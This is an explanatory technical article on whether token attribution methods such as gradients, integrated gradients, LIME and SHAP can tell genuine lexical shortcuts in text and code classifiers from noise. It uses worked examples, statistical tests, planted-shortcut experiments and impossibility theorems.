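# Telling lexical shortcuts from noise in the token attributions of text and code classifiers

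## What a highly attributed word does and does not say

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed classes. It might mark a comment as toxic or harmless, a film review as positive or negative, or a function in a computer program as vulnerable or safe. Developers give a model thousands of correctly labelled examples instead of writing the sorting rules themselves. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match most of those labels. For a new input, the model computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

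A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. The word "token" can refer to either a type or an occurrence. A token type is an item in the model's vocabulary, such as *not*. An occurrence is one appearance of that item in an input, so a review that contains *not* three times has three occurrences of one type.

An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and gives each token occurrence a number for its contribution to the output. Many papers call this number a salience or importance score, and developers usually see it as a coloured highlight over the text. The number describes one occurrence in one input, but developers want to draw a conclusion about the word type, such as that the classifier uses *not* as a shortcut to the label.

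*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that can be expected to fail once the data shifts slightly. A lexical shortcut is such a rule based on the presence of particular words. Three cases come up often. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task rely on negation words such as *nobody* as a sign of contradiction. In toxicity detection, classifiers give high scores to harmless sentences that contain identity words such as *gay*. In film reviews, a rating such as "7 out of 10" can outweigh everything else the reviewer wrote.

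The training data contain these rules. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces the negation words to crowd workers, who had to write a sentence that was definitely false given a premise and often did so just by negating something. In the data behind *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every example with the words "nobody is" is labeled "contradiction". Such a link between a word and a class is a label association. It is a property of the data, and a given model may or may not exploit it, as *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out.

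### An invented example

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A classifier labels functions written in C as vulnerable or safe. Its developers test it on 2,000 functions, which contain 5,000 token types in total, and run an attribution method in which a positive score means that a token pushed the prediction towards "vulnerable". If a word occurs several times in a function, they average its scores within that function, so that each function counts once for that word.

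Two token types receive high attributions. One is `memcpy`, the standard C function that copies a block of memory. It does not check whether the destination has enough room, so a wrong length can overwrite neighbouring memory, which attackers exploit. The other is `proj_log`, which one software project calls to write to its log file.

| | `memcpy` | `proj_log` |
|---|---|---|
| Functions containing the word | 400 | 100 |
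| Average attribution | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation across functions | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A security engineer would probably nod at `memcpy` and frown at `proj_log`. The table justifies neither reaction yet.

The worry about `proj_log` has a basis in published work. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) describes a detector that combines token counts with simple code measurements. It scored 0.642 on a random split of the data, where 1 means ranking every vulnerable function above every safe one, but only 0.43 to 0.44 on projects absent from its training data. Its token features were also sensitive to renaming identifiers. Reliance on project-specific names would produce a drop like this, but new projects also differ from old ones in many other ways.

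### Four claims about one word

Someone who sees `proj_log` highlighted in one function and reports that the classifier is biased has made four claims at once:

1. `proj_log` scored high on this input.
2. `proj_log` scores high systematically, across many inputs.
3. The model relies on `proj_log`, meaning that its output changes because the word is there.
4. This reliance is a bias, meaning that the task does not justify it.

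Any of these can be true while the next one down is false.

A high score in one input doesn't show that the model relies on that word in general. The token `proj_log` might score 0.9 in one function, where it happens to sit beside a pointer to freed memory, and close to zero everywhere else. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, similarly point out that a very high score for *not* in one example of a contradiction leaves open whether the model ignores the context whenever *not* appears. The score also depends on the attribution method. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which, for the same model, *eastwood* gets the highest score of all tokens from one common method, the lowest from two others and a middling one from a fourth. A developer who suspected that the model reacts to actors' names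 could find support for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

Looking across many inputs helps distinguish shortcuts from noise. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews from the standard IMDB dataset, all classified as negative by their model, and grouped them by their highest-scoring tokens. In one of the five groups, with about 5% of the reviews, the top tokens were 10, 4, 3, the slash and 2. One highlighted "3" could have been a fluke, but numbers ranked highest across a whole group of reviews, and the ratings in the text explain this pattern.

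A word can score high consistently even if the model doesn't rely on it, because many attribution methods never remove the word to see what happens. Some use the gradient, which is the slope of the output for a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word inside the model. That slope can be steep even when removing the whole word barely changes the output. `proj_log` could then score high in function after function even though deleting it would have almost no effect. In 2022, Chakraborty and colleagues applied attribution methods to four real vulnerability detectors and found that the top-scoring code mostly had no connection with the vulnerability. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025), which recounts that result, warns that such a mismatch may reflect a weakness in the explanation method rather than in the detector.

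Showing that a classifier relies on a word requires changing the input. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, built a tool that searches for small edits that reverse a prediction. In one film review, it changed "7/10" to "4/10" and left the praise intact, and the prediction went from positive to negative.

A single review does not show how large the effect is. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 reviews with a rating in the text and changed only the rating. Removing it reversed 9% of the predictions, inverting it (so that a 1 became a 9) reversed 34%, and substituting the most misleading rating possible reversed 38%. So their model relied partly on ratings, but in most reviews the other words were enough to keep the prediction the same. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, write that "7 out of 10"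 alone is enough for a positive prediction even if the rest of the review turns negative. That seems too strong as a general statement about such classifiers.

Finally, a model can be right to rely on a word. Suppose that replacing `memcpy` with a harmless call makes the invented classifier much less likely to answer "vulnerable". The classifier relies on `memcpy`, but a good reviewer of C code would also look harder at a function that copies memory. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, observe that every model is designed to express some bias. A toxicity classifier, for example, is supposed to give toxic comments higher scores. They therefore define unintended bias more narrowly, as a model performing better for comments with some identity words than for comments with others.

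Whether a highly attributed word counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treat ratings as an artifact because they assume the classifier should infer sentiment from free text. If a film site only wants to sort reviews by how favorable they are, using the rating makes sense. People disagree about which associations are legitimate, and attribution scores can't settle that disagreement.

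### Telling a systematic score from luck

Whether a word scores high systematically is a statistical question, and five terms come up constantly. The worked numbers belong to the invented classifier.

- The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, here that the average attribution of `proj_log` over all functions of this kind is zero.
- The standard error is the typical distance between an average from a sample and the true average. For *n* independent scores with standard deviation *s* it is *s*/√*n*, which gives 0.40/√100 = 0.04 for `proj_log` and 0.50/√400 = 0.025 for `memcpy`.
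- A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true average in 95% of repeated samples. It runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed average: 0.04 to 0.20 for `proj_log`, 0.10 to 0.20 for `memcpy`.
- The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. `proj_log` lies three standard errors from zero, for a p-value of about 0.003, and `memcpy` lies six, for about two in a billion.
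- The effect size is the magnitude of the effect, whatever the certainty about it. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives 0.3 for both words.

The words in the last two lines have the same effect size, but their p-values differ by a factor of more than a million. This difference comes entirely from the number of functions, 400 against 100. A small p-value therefore does not show that a word is important. It is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.

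There are other reasons to doubt the 0.003. With 5,000 token types, around 13 would reach a p-value that low by chance even if no word had any effect, so a search through the vocabulary needs a correction for the number of tests. The standard error formula also assumes that the functions are independent, but the 100 functions with `proj_log` come from one project, where programmers copy each other's code. Finally, some methods only produce positive scores, so every word averages above zero, and it makes more sense to compare a word's average with those of similar words than with zero.

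### What each mistake costs

A false alarm occurs when developers call a word a shortcut but it is not one, or the model has good reason to use it. They usually respond by "debiasing" the classifier, which means deleting or masking the word, or changing the training data and retraining. If the word is `memcpy`, this removes a real clue, and the new classifier misses vulnerable functions that the old one caught.

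Crude attempts to remove a shortcut can also create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues consider deleting every contradiction that contains *no* from the training data. The remaining examples with *no* would then be mostly neutral sentences and entailments (sentences that follow from the premise), so the word would become a false clue in the other direction. A less drastic remedy is to add counterfactual edits, which are copies of training examples with small changes. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) studies this method in hate speech and sexism detection, using copies whose labels change with the edit. Models trained this way tend to give more weight to identity words, which may lead them to flag innocent posts, including reports by people who have faced hate speech.

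Some repairs do little damage. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless texts with identity words to 127,820 training comments. They measured the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. It rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on test sentences built around identity words, and went from 0.960 to 0.959 on ordinary comments. If the identity words had not been a shortcut, a repair like this would have wasted some work but done little harm. Deleting data or words is riskier when the evidence for a shortcut is weak.

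A miss is harder to notice, because the classifier still does well on the test data. These usually come from the same source as the training data, so the same shortcut works on them. In the version of MultiNLI (a large inference dataset) that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples are entailments with a negation word, so a model that treats negation as contradiction rarely makes a mistake there by doing so. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise, then split the test set of SNLI, another inference dataset, into an easy part that this classifier got right and a hard part that it got wrong. The best of three models that also saw the premise scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

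A shortcut can mislead a classifier even if it is rare in the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tied actors' names to positive or negative film reviews in 0.3% of the training set. Adding a misleading name to test reviews cut accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points. When 1% of the training reviews contained these actors' names, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name.

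*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial content moderation services in 2024 and found that they also frequently rely on words for social groups to predict hate speech. Google's service marked 385 of 400 partly machine-written statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. Such error counts aren't enough to identify which words caused the errors, and the services may have changed since. All five services also let through hate speech that avoids slurs and names no group, which reliance on conspicuous words would help explain.

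## How attribution scores are computed and whether they find known shortcuts

A neural classifier turns each token occurrence into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the base version of BERT, the language model behind many text classifiers). Here *x*ᵢ is the embedding of the token in position *i*, and *f* is the model's raw score for one class, called the logit, which a further function converts into a probability. Some attribution methods use the slope of *f*, and others hide tokens and record how the output changes.

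### Methods that use the slope

The gradient of *f* at *x*ᵢ, written ∇ᵢ*f*, contains one slope for each number in the embedding. Developers have to combine these slopes into a single attribution for the token. The L2 norm squares the slopes, adds them up and takes the square root. The L1 norm adds their absolute values, and the mean averages them with their signs. If a token has just two slopes, 3 and −3, the L2 norm is about 4.2, the L1 norm is 6 and the mean is 0. Norms are never negative, so they measure how sensitive the model is to a token but not which class the token moves the prediction towards.

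Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

score(*i*) = ∇ᵢ*f* · *x*ᵢ

This score has a sign, but it still uses only the slope at the input itself. A well-trained model's output often levels off, so the slope there can be close to zero even for a word that matters a lot. Integrated gradients addresses this by measuring the slope at many points between the input and a baseline *b*, which is an artificial input that stands for "no information":

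score(*i*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵢ*f*(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), for *k* = 1, …, *m*

The developer picks a baseline *b*, moves from it to the real input *x* in *m* equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. With enough steps and a smooth enough model, the scores of all tokens add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a property called completeness. Choosing a baseline is difficult for text because there is no obvious empty input. People use all-zero embeddings or the embedding of a special token for padding, masked words or unknown words.

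### Methods that hide tokens

LIME makes many copies of one input, hides a random subset of tokens in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, by choosing the weights *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ)²

Here *z* is one copy, *z*ᵢ is 1 if token *i* is visible and 0 if hidden, and π(*z*) gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. The weight *w*ᵢ is the attribution of token *i*. The developer has to choose the number of copies and what replaces a hidden token.

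SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that all tokens start out hidden and someone reveals them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a token is the average change in the output at the moment of its reveal, over all possible orders:

score(*i*) = Σ_S [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] · ( *f*(S and *i*) − *f*(S) )

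For an input of *n* tokens, a token's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when that token is added to a set S of the other tokens, taken over every possible S. The output *f*(S) is computed with only the tokens in S visible. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) describe the usual implementation, which fills the hidden places with values from a baseline, such as other training examples, and averages the results. A text of 20 tokens has 524,288 sets S for each token, so the software samples them. Shapley values are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the output with every token visible and the output with none visible. They also split joint effects, so if the output rises by 1 only when two particular words are both visible, each word gets 0.5.

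### Two tokens worked by hand

Suppose that the invented vulnerability classifier sees only two tokens, and that each embedding is a single number: 2 for `memcpy` and 1 for `proj_log`. Its score for "vulnerable" is

*f* = 4 · min(*x*₁, 1) + *x*₂

where *x*₁ belongs to `memcpy` and *x*₂ to `proj_log`. The contribution of `memcpy` levels off once *x*₁ reaches 1. For this input *f* is 4 + 1 = 5. Setting `memcpy` to zero lowers it to 1, and setting `proj_log` to zero lowers it only to 4.

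At *x*₁ = 2, the slope for `memcpy` is 0 because the score has levelled off. The slope for `proj_log` is 1. Gradient norm and gradient times input therefore both give 0 to `memcpy` and 1 to `proj_log`.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline moves *x*₁ from 0 to 2. The slope is 4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 4. (With only five steps, the slopes are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 3.2.) The score for `proj_log` is 1, so the two scores add up to 5, as completeness requires. For Shapley values, revealing `memcpy` raises the output by 4 whether it is revealed first (from 0 to 4) or second (from 1 to 5), so its score is again 4.

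| Method | `memcpy` | `proj_log` |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, zeros for hidden tokens | 4 | 1 |
| LIME with all four combinations, zeros for hidden tokens | 4 | 1 |

A developer using the gradient would report that the classifier's score depends on the logging call and not on `memcpy`, while one using integrated gradients would report that `memcpy` matters four times as much as the logging call. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a slight change in the embedding, and integrated gradients measures the effect of the whole change from the baseline. The integrated-gradients result therefore depends on the baseline. If the mask token that replaces `memcpy` had the embedding 1, the path would start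 where the score has already levelled off, and `memcpy` would get 0 again.

### Planting a rule to see which methods find it

In a real classifier nobody knows the right answer in advance. Bastings and colleagues got around this by planting shortcuts, in six steps:

1. Choose a kind of shortcut that the attribution method should be able to find.
2. Insert it into copies of real examples, label these copies by the shortcut alone, and add them to the training data. Also build a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
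3. Train one model on the original data and another of the same design on the mixed data, and check that both do about equally well on ordinary test examples.
4. Verify that the model trained on the mixed data uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of each test example with every attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

They planted three rules, using made-up tokens that appear nowhere in the original data. In the single-token rule, #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1. In the token-in-context rule, #0 and #1 determine the class only if a third special token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first determines the class. The rules with two tokens imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing on its own. To stop the model from reacting to one special token alone, they also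 scattered single special tokens through part of the original data without changing the labels.

The fourth step is to test both models on the synthetic test set. Accuracy close to 100% for the model trained on the mixed data shows that it learned the rule, and chance accuracy for the model trained without the rule shows that no other words give the label away. The lowest accuracy with the rule was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Every model trained without the rule got 50%, which is chance. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

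The main measure is precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of planted tokens in the rule. It is the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that are planted ones, averaged over the test examples. A second measure, mean rank, counts how far down the ranking one must go to collect all the planted tokens. The experiment used short film review sentences (SST2), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. With three rules for each, this makes nine datasets. These are some of the precision results for SST2:

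| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
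| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 0.99 or more on seven of the nine datasets. It scored 0.96 and 0.87 on the other two, which used two-token rules in the long IMDB reviews. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline missed the single planted token in 71% of the short sentences, although the model's prediction depended completely on that token.

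The order largely reversed for the LSTM. Gradient times input beat the L2 norm on seven datasets, tied on one, and lost on the token-in-context rule in IMDB, by 0.35 to 0.50. The team suspects, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer, make its gradients less noisy.

A precision near 0.5 on a two-token rule usually means the method found one token and missed the other, which can be very far down the ranking. In the IMDB token-in-context test with the LSTM, finding both tokens meant going 212 places down the gradient times input ranking on average, compared with 161 for a random ordering. Negative scores may explain this, since a planted token with a negative score goes to the bottom of the ranking. A developer who read only the top few words would see half the rule and might misunderstand it.

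### Small settings with large effects

Two teams can both report using "the gradient" or "integrated gradients" and still get very different rankings from the same model. When Bastings and colleagues tested BERT on SST2, the mean of the gradient found the planted token with a precision of 0.41, against 0.99 for the norm, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel out in the mean. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used the mean, partly because they considered norms unsuitable without a sign, and found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute that low rate to the use of the mean, but this can hardly be the whole explanation, since the mean did about three times as well in their own test.

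The precision of integrated gradients depended far more on the baseline than on the number of steps. For BERT on the single-token rule in IMDB, precision was 0.99 with the mask token as baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the padding token. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed precision little. Explaining the probability instead of the logit made no real difference to the other gradient methods, but it lowered the precision of integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.69 to 0.27 on the single-token toxicity rule.

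LIME's precision depended on the number of copies and the replacement token. On the same toxicity rule, its precision on BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000, and using 3,000 added little. On the token-in-context rule in SST2, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token but only 0.62 with the mask token.

All these numbers come from one trained copy of each model and one run, so they don't measure how much results vary between retrained models. They also date from 2021. The BERT model had 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and current language models can have thousands of times as many. The recommendation to use the L2 norm for BERT may not apply to these larger models, since it already didn't apply to the LSTM.

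Every ranking has a word at the top, even if the model has learned no shortcut, so the developers looking at `proj_log` need to know how often a top-ranked word turns out to be a shortcut. Precision at *k* does not measure this, only how often a method finds a rule that is certainly there.

### Weaker shortcuts and newer models

A token like #0 has no meaning and predicts the label perfectly, which real shortcuts rarely do. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted the ordinary word "honestly" in Yelp reviews. At full strength, they inserted it into none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. To weaken the rule, they multiplied these percentages by 0.8 or 0.6.

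After training BERT on these reviews, the team averaged the SHAP values of the planted word over 100 test reviews. At full strength, "honestly" averaged 1.58 for the five-star class and −0.85 for the one-star class, while other tokens stayed within 0.01 of zero. Reducing the strength by a fifth, to 0.8, cut the five-star average by two thirds, to 0.53, and shrank the one-star average to −0.23. When the team planted a phrase chosen at random from 15, such as "frankly speaking", instead of one fixed word, the five-star average fell from 0.33 to 0.08. SHAP values therefore had the right sign and followed the strength of the shortcut, though not in proportion to it.

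However, the size of a SHAP value is a poor guide to how much damage a shortcut does. In another version, a sentence at the start of each review named a country, mostly for high ratings, or a city, mostly for low ones. Country names had an average SHAP value of only 0.19 for the five-star class. But when the team reversed the association in the test data, BERT's macro F1 (a measure of accuracy that counts all classes equally, with a maximum of 1) was 0.33 lower than on test data with the original association. The gap was 0.31 for "honestly", which had a SHAP value eight times as large. Part of the reason is that the shortcut also included city names, which indicated low ratings. In AFR, a version of BERT retrained to resist shortcuts, the average for country names even rose slightly, from 0.09 to 0.11, as the association became weaker.

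Zhou and colleagues also planted "honestly" in the training data of three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The gap in macro F1 was 0.04 for Llama2-7b, 0.10 for Llama3-8b and 0.56 for Llama2-13b, so a larger model can learn a planted word too. They did not compute SHAP values for these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether SHAP would have found the word.

In the experiment that tied actors' names to positive or negative film reviews, Eshuijs and colleagues looked for a method that suits generative language models. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model that reads from left to right, and had it answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive. They swapped internal values between runs with different names and traced the effect of a planted name to a few attention heads in the late layers. Attention heads are components that move information from some token positions to others. These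 heads responded to the name and pushed the output towards one label, largely regardless of the rest of the review.

Their Head-based Token Attribution turns this finding into a score. It runs the model once and keeps the heads H whose output shifts the balance between the two labels by more than a threshold. The score of token *i* is then

HTA(*i*) = Σ A(*h*, *i*) · LD(*h*, *i*), summed over the heads *h* in H

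A(*h*, *i*) is the share of attention that head *h* gives to position *i*. LD(*h*, *i*) is the difference between the two label scores that the head would produce from the information stored at position *i*.

The researchers tested each of 1,000 positive reviews once with a planted name and once with a random one, and compared the names' scores. Head-based Token Attribution and LIME were about equally good at ranking planted names above random ones, and both did better than integrated gradients. Head-based Token Attribution left a wider gap between the two groups relative to their spread, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. Switching off the selected heads reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 30 percentage points to 6, which is good evidence that the shortcut depends on those heads.

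The method has limits, most of which its developers point out. They tested it on one kind of shortcut and one kind of model, and later layers might cancel the label information that the score counts. The score also belongs to a position in the text, where the model may already have combined several words. In "4/10", for example, the "10" gets a higher score than the "4", because the rating is only complete at the "10". If the model gathers the meaning of a whole sentence at the final full stop, the full stop could get a high score, and counting which token types score high would then make punctuation look like a shortcut.

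For generative models, it is also unclear what the scores should explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to short answers OLMoE-1B-7B gave to 120 questions. The tokens the model had already written received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. A classifier that outputs its label immediately avoids this problem. If it writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning can receive much of the attribution, so a low score for an input word doesn't show that the word had no influence.

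OLMoE is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and Nguyen found that the scores then often fail to add up as completeness requires. Keeping the choice fixed reduced the error substantially. This suggests that formulas from the BERT era need checking before people rely on them in newer designs, although the test did not use planted shortcuts.

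### When nobody knows what to look for

All the planted-word tests are easier than real debugging because the experimenters knew the suspicious words and examined inputs that contained them. If a planted name appears in 0.3% of reviews, a developer who reads the highlights on 100 random reviews has a 74% chance of never seeing it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with images. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they tied one class to an artifact (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They classed a model as faulty if adding the artifact switched more than 85% of suitable test images to that class, and as normal if none of the three artifacts did so for more than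 10%.

They then compared attribution maps on a similarity scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. When a bone-age model relied on the tag and the tag was in the image, maps from the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) scored 0.65 to 0.67 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. So these methods could confirm a visible artifact that people already suspected, but they struggled with the blur even when people suspected it.

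To imitate a developer who does not know about the tag, the team compared maps of faulty and normal models on images without it. They conclude that the methods fail to reveal the problem, but the numbers are less clear. For the same three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the team's own scale, so the maps did differ. However, a real developer has no normal model to compare with, and a difference between maps doesn't show that a hospital tag is the cause.

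The false alarms are more worrying. Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged images to normal models, which ignored the tag, and the attribution maps still resembled the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. The similarity was above 0.4 for every method in all three tasks. A conspicuous feature can evidently receive attribution even when it has little effect on the prediction.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For faulty models, the median answer was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had heard about possible artifacts beforehand. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only when a warning about the artifacts was combined with a method that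 tests the model for concepts people name in advance.

The team warns that these results may not apply to text. A suspicious word is easier to spot than a blurred background, and software can count it across thousands of inputs, which should help people find shortcuts that nobody suspected. These advantages help less with the false alarms, which occurred with the tag, the image artifact most like a word.

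### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution methods that are complete and linear cannot guarantee correct conclusions about a model. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients under mild conditions, but LIME and the plain gradient do not.

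The two-token classifier illustrates the core of the proof. In a model that adds up separate contributions, completeness and linearity leave only one possible score for `memcpy`, which is its contribution at the actual input minus its contribution at the baseline. With a zero baseline, this is 4 · min(2, 1) − 0 = 4. Replacing that part of the model with 2 · *x*₁ gives 2 · 2 − 0, which is also 4. The score therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though small changes in the embedding around *x*₁ = 2 affect the new model's output and not the original's. One can also produce any score by changing the model near the baseline while leaving it untouched around the actual input.

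The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest. The other is that the range of possible models is rich enough to include such patched-together functions, which holds for neural networks of reasonable size. Now take any procedure that looks only at the attribution scores and decides whether the output is sensitive to a feature in that neighbourhood. Let its sensitivity be the probability that it recognises a sensitive model, and its specificity the probability that it clears an insensitive one, each for the least favourable model. Then

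specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the procedure is no better than guessing in the worst case.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but most models are not the worst case, and the theorem still allows integrated gradients to find every planted token in the LSTM. To test whether ordinary models also cause trouble, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

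The theorem applies less directly to words because it concerns small changes in a continuous feature, whereas developers usually want to know what happens when a whole word is removed. In both versions of the two-token model, the score of 4 equals the drop in output when `memcpy` goes to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word has only two, present and absent.

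This works only when words contribute separately, and in language they often don't. Suppose a sentiment model gives an empty text 0, "not" −2, "bad" −1 and "not bad" +1. Revealing "not" first changes the output by −2, and revealing it after "bad" changes it by +2, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is exactly 0. Yet deleting "not" from "not bad" moves the output from +1 to −1 and reverses the prediction, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the 0 that the model ignores the word.

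The theorem leaves several options open. The plain gradient shows whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, and if the model itself is linear, all the usual methods describe it correctly. The most general option is to skip attribution and run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features together, for models whose output never changes faster than their input. The test would catch more than 90% of models whose output moves by over 1% when those features change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the test suits developers who already have a short list of suspect words.

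## Why the same word gets different scores

In the invented example, the attribution of `proj_log` averages 0.12 across 100 functions with a standard deviation of 0.40, so the word probably gets a negative score in many of them. Some of this spread comes from the code around the word, and some may come from random sampling inside the attribution method. The table doesn't show how scores vary between trained models or scoring methods, because the developers used only one of each.

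Some of these differences are random and some are systematic. Random variation raises some scores and lowers others, so its effect shrinks when developers average over more cases. Systematic error pushes the score in the same direction every time. In the two-token classifier, the gradient misses the effect of removing `memcpy` and gives it 0 on every run, so averaging more runs doesn't correct the score. A poor choice of baseline or vector norm causes systematic error.

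### Random sampling inside LIME and SHAP

A plain gradient gives the same score each time for the same model and input. LIME and SHAP usually don't, because they test only a random sample of the possible sets of visible tokens. Developers can measure this noise by rerunning the method on the same model and input with different random seeds.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, work out how fast the noise shrinks. The simplest estimate of a Shapley value draws *n* random sets S of the other tokens and averages the change in output when token *j* joins each set:

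score(*j*) = (1/*n*) Σ ( *f*(S and *j*) − *f*(S) )

This estimate is correct on average, and its variance is σⱼ²/*n*, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of a single change. Four times as many samples therefore halve the noise. To show at the 5% level that token *j* really ranks above token *k*, each token needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 / (score(*j*) − score(*k*)))² · (σⱼ² + σₖ²)

samples. If both standard deviations are 0.4, a gap of 0.10 between the scores requires about 123 samples per token, and a gap of 0.02 requires about 3,070. Long texts contain many tokens with nearly equal scores, so their exact order is expensive to establish.

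Goldwasser and Hooker also provide tests that certify the top of a ranking. The procedure compares the highest-scoring feature with each of the others, using p-values that correct for choosing that feature because it scored highest. If every p-value is at most α, the procedure certifies first place and moves on to second, stopping at the first failure. The chance of certifying any wrong rank is at most α. A variant certifies the set of the top *K* features without their order. Sampling until the ordinary test succeeds would produce too many false results, so they also provide versions that allow for repeated testing.

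To check the error rates, the pair took 30 inputs from each of five tabular datasets and ran two Shapley estimators 50 times on each input. The rate of wrong certificates stayed at or below α in all 60 settings. But on a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, the test with α = 0.05 could not certify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

This guarantee covers only sampling noise. A token certified as first would still come first with unlimited samples, given the same model, input and baseline for filling in hidden tokens. A retrained model could put another token first, and if the baseline is misleading, the test will certify a misleading ranking. The guarantee also assumes that the scores are independent, unbiased and roughly normally distributed. The theory extends to averages over many inputs, but these experiments tested only rankings for single inputs, none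 of which was text.

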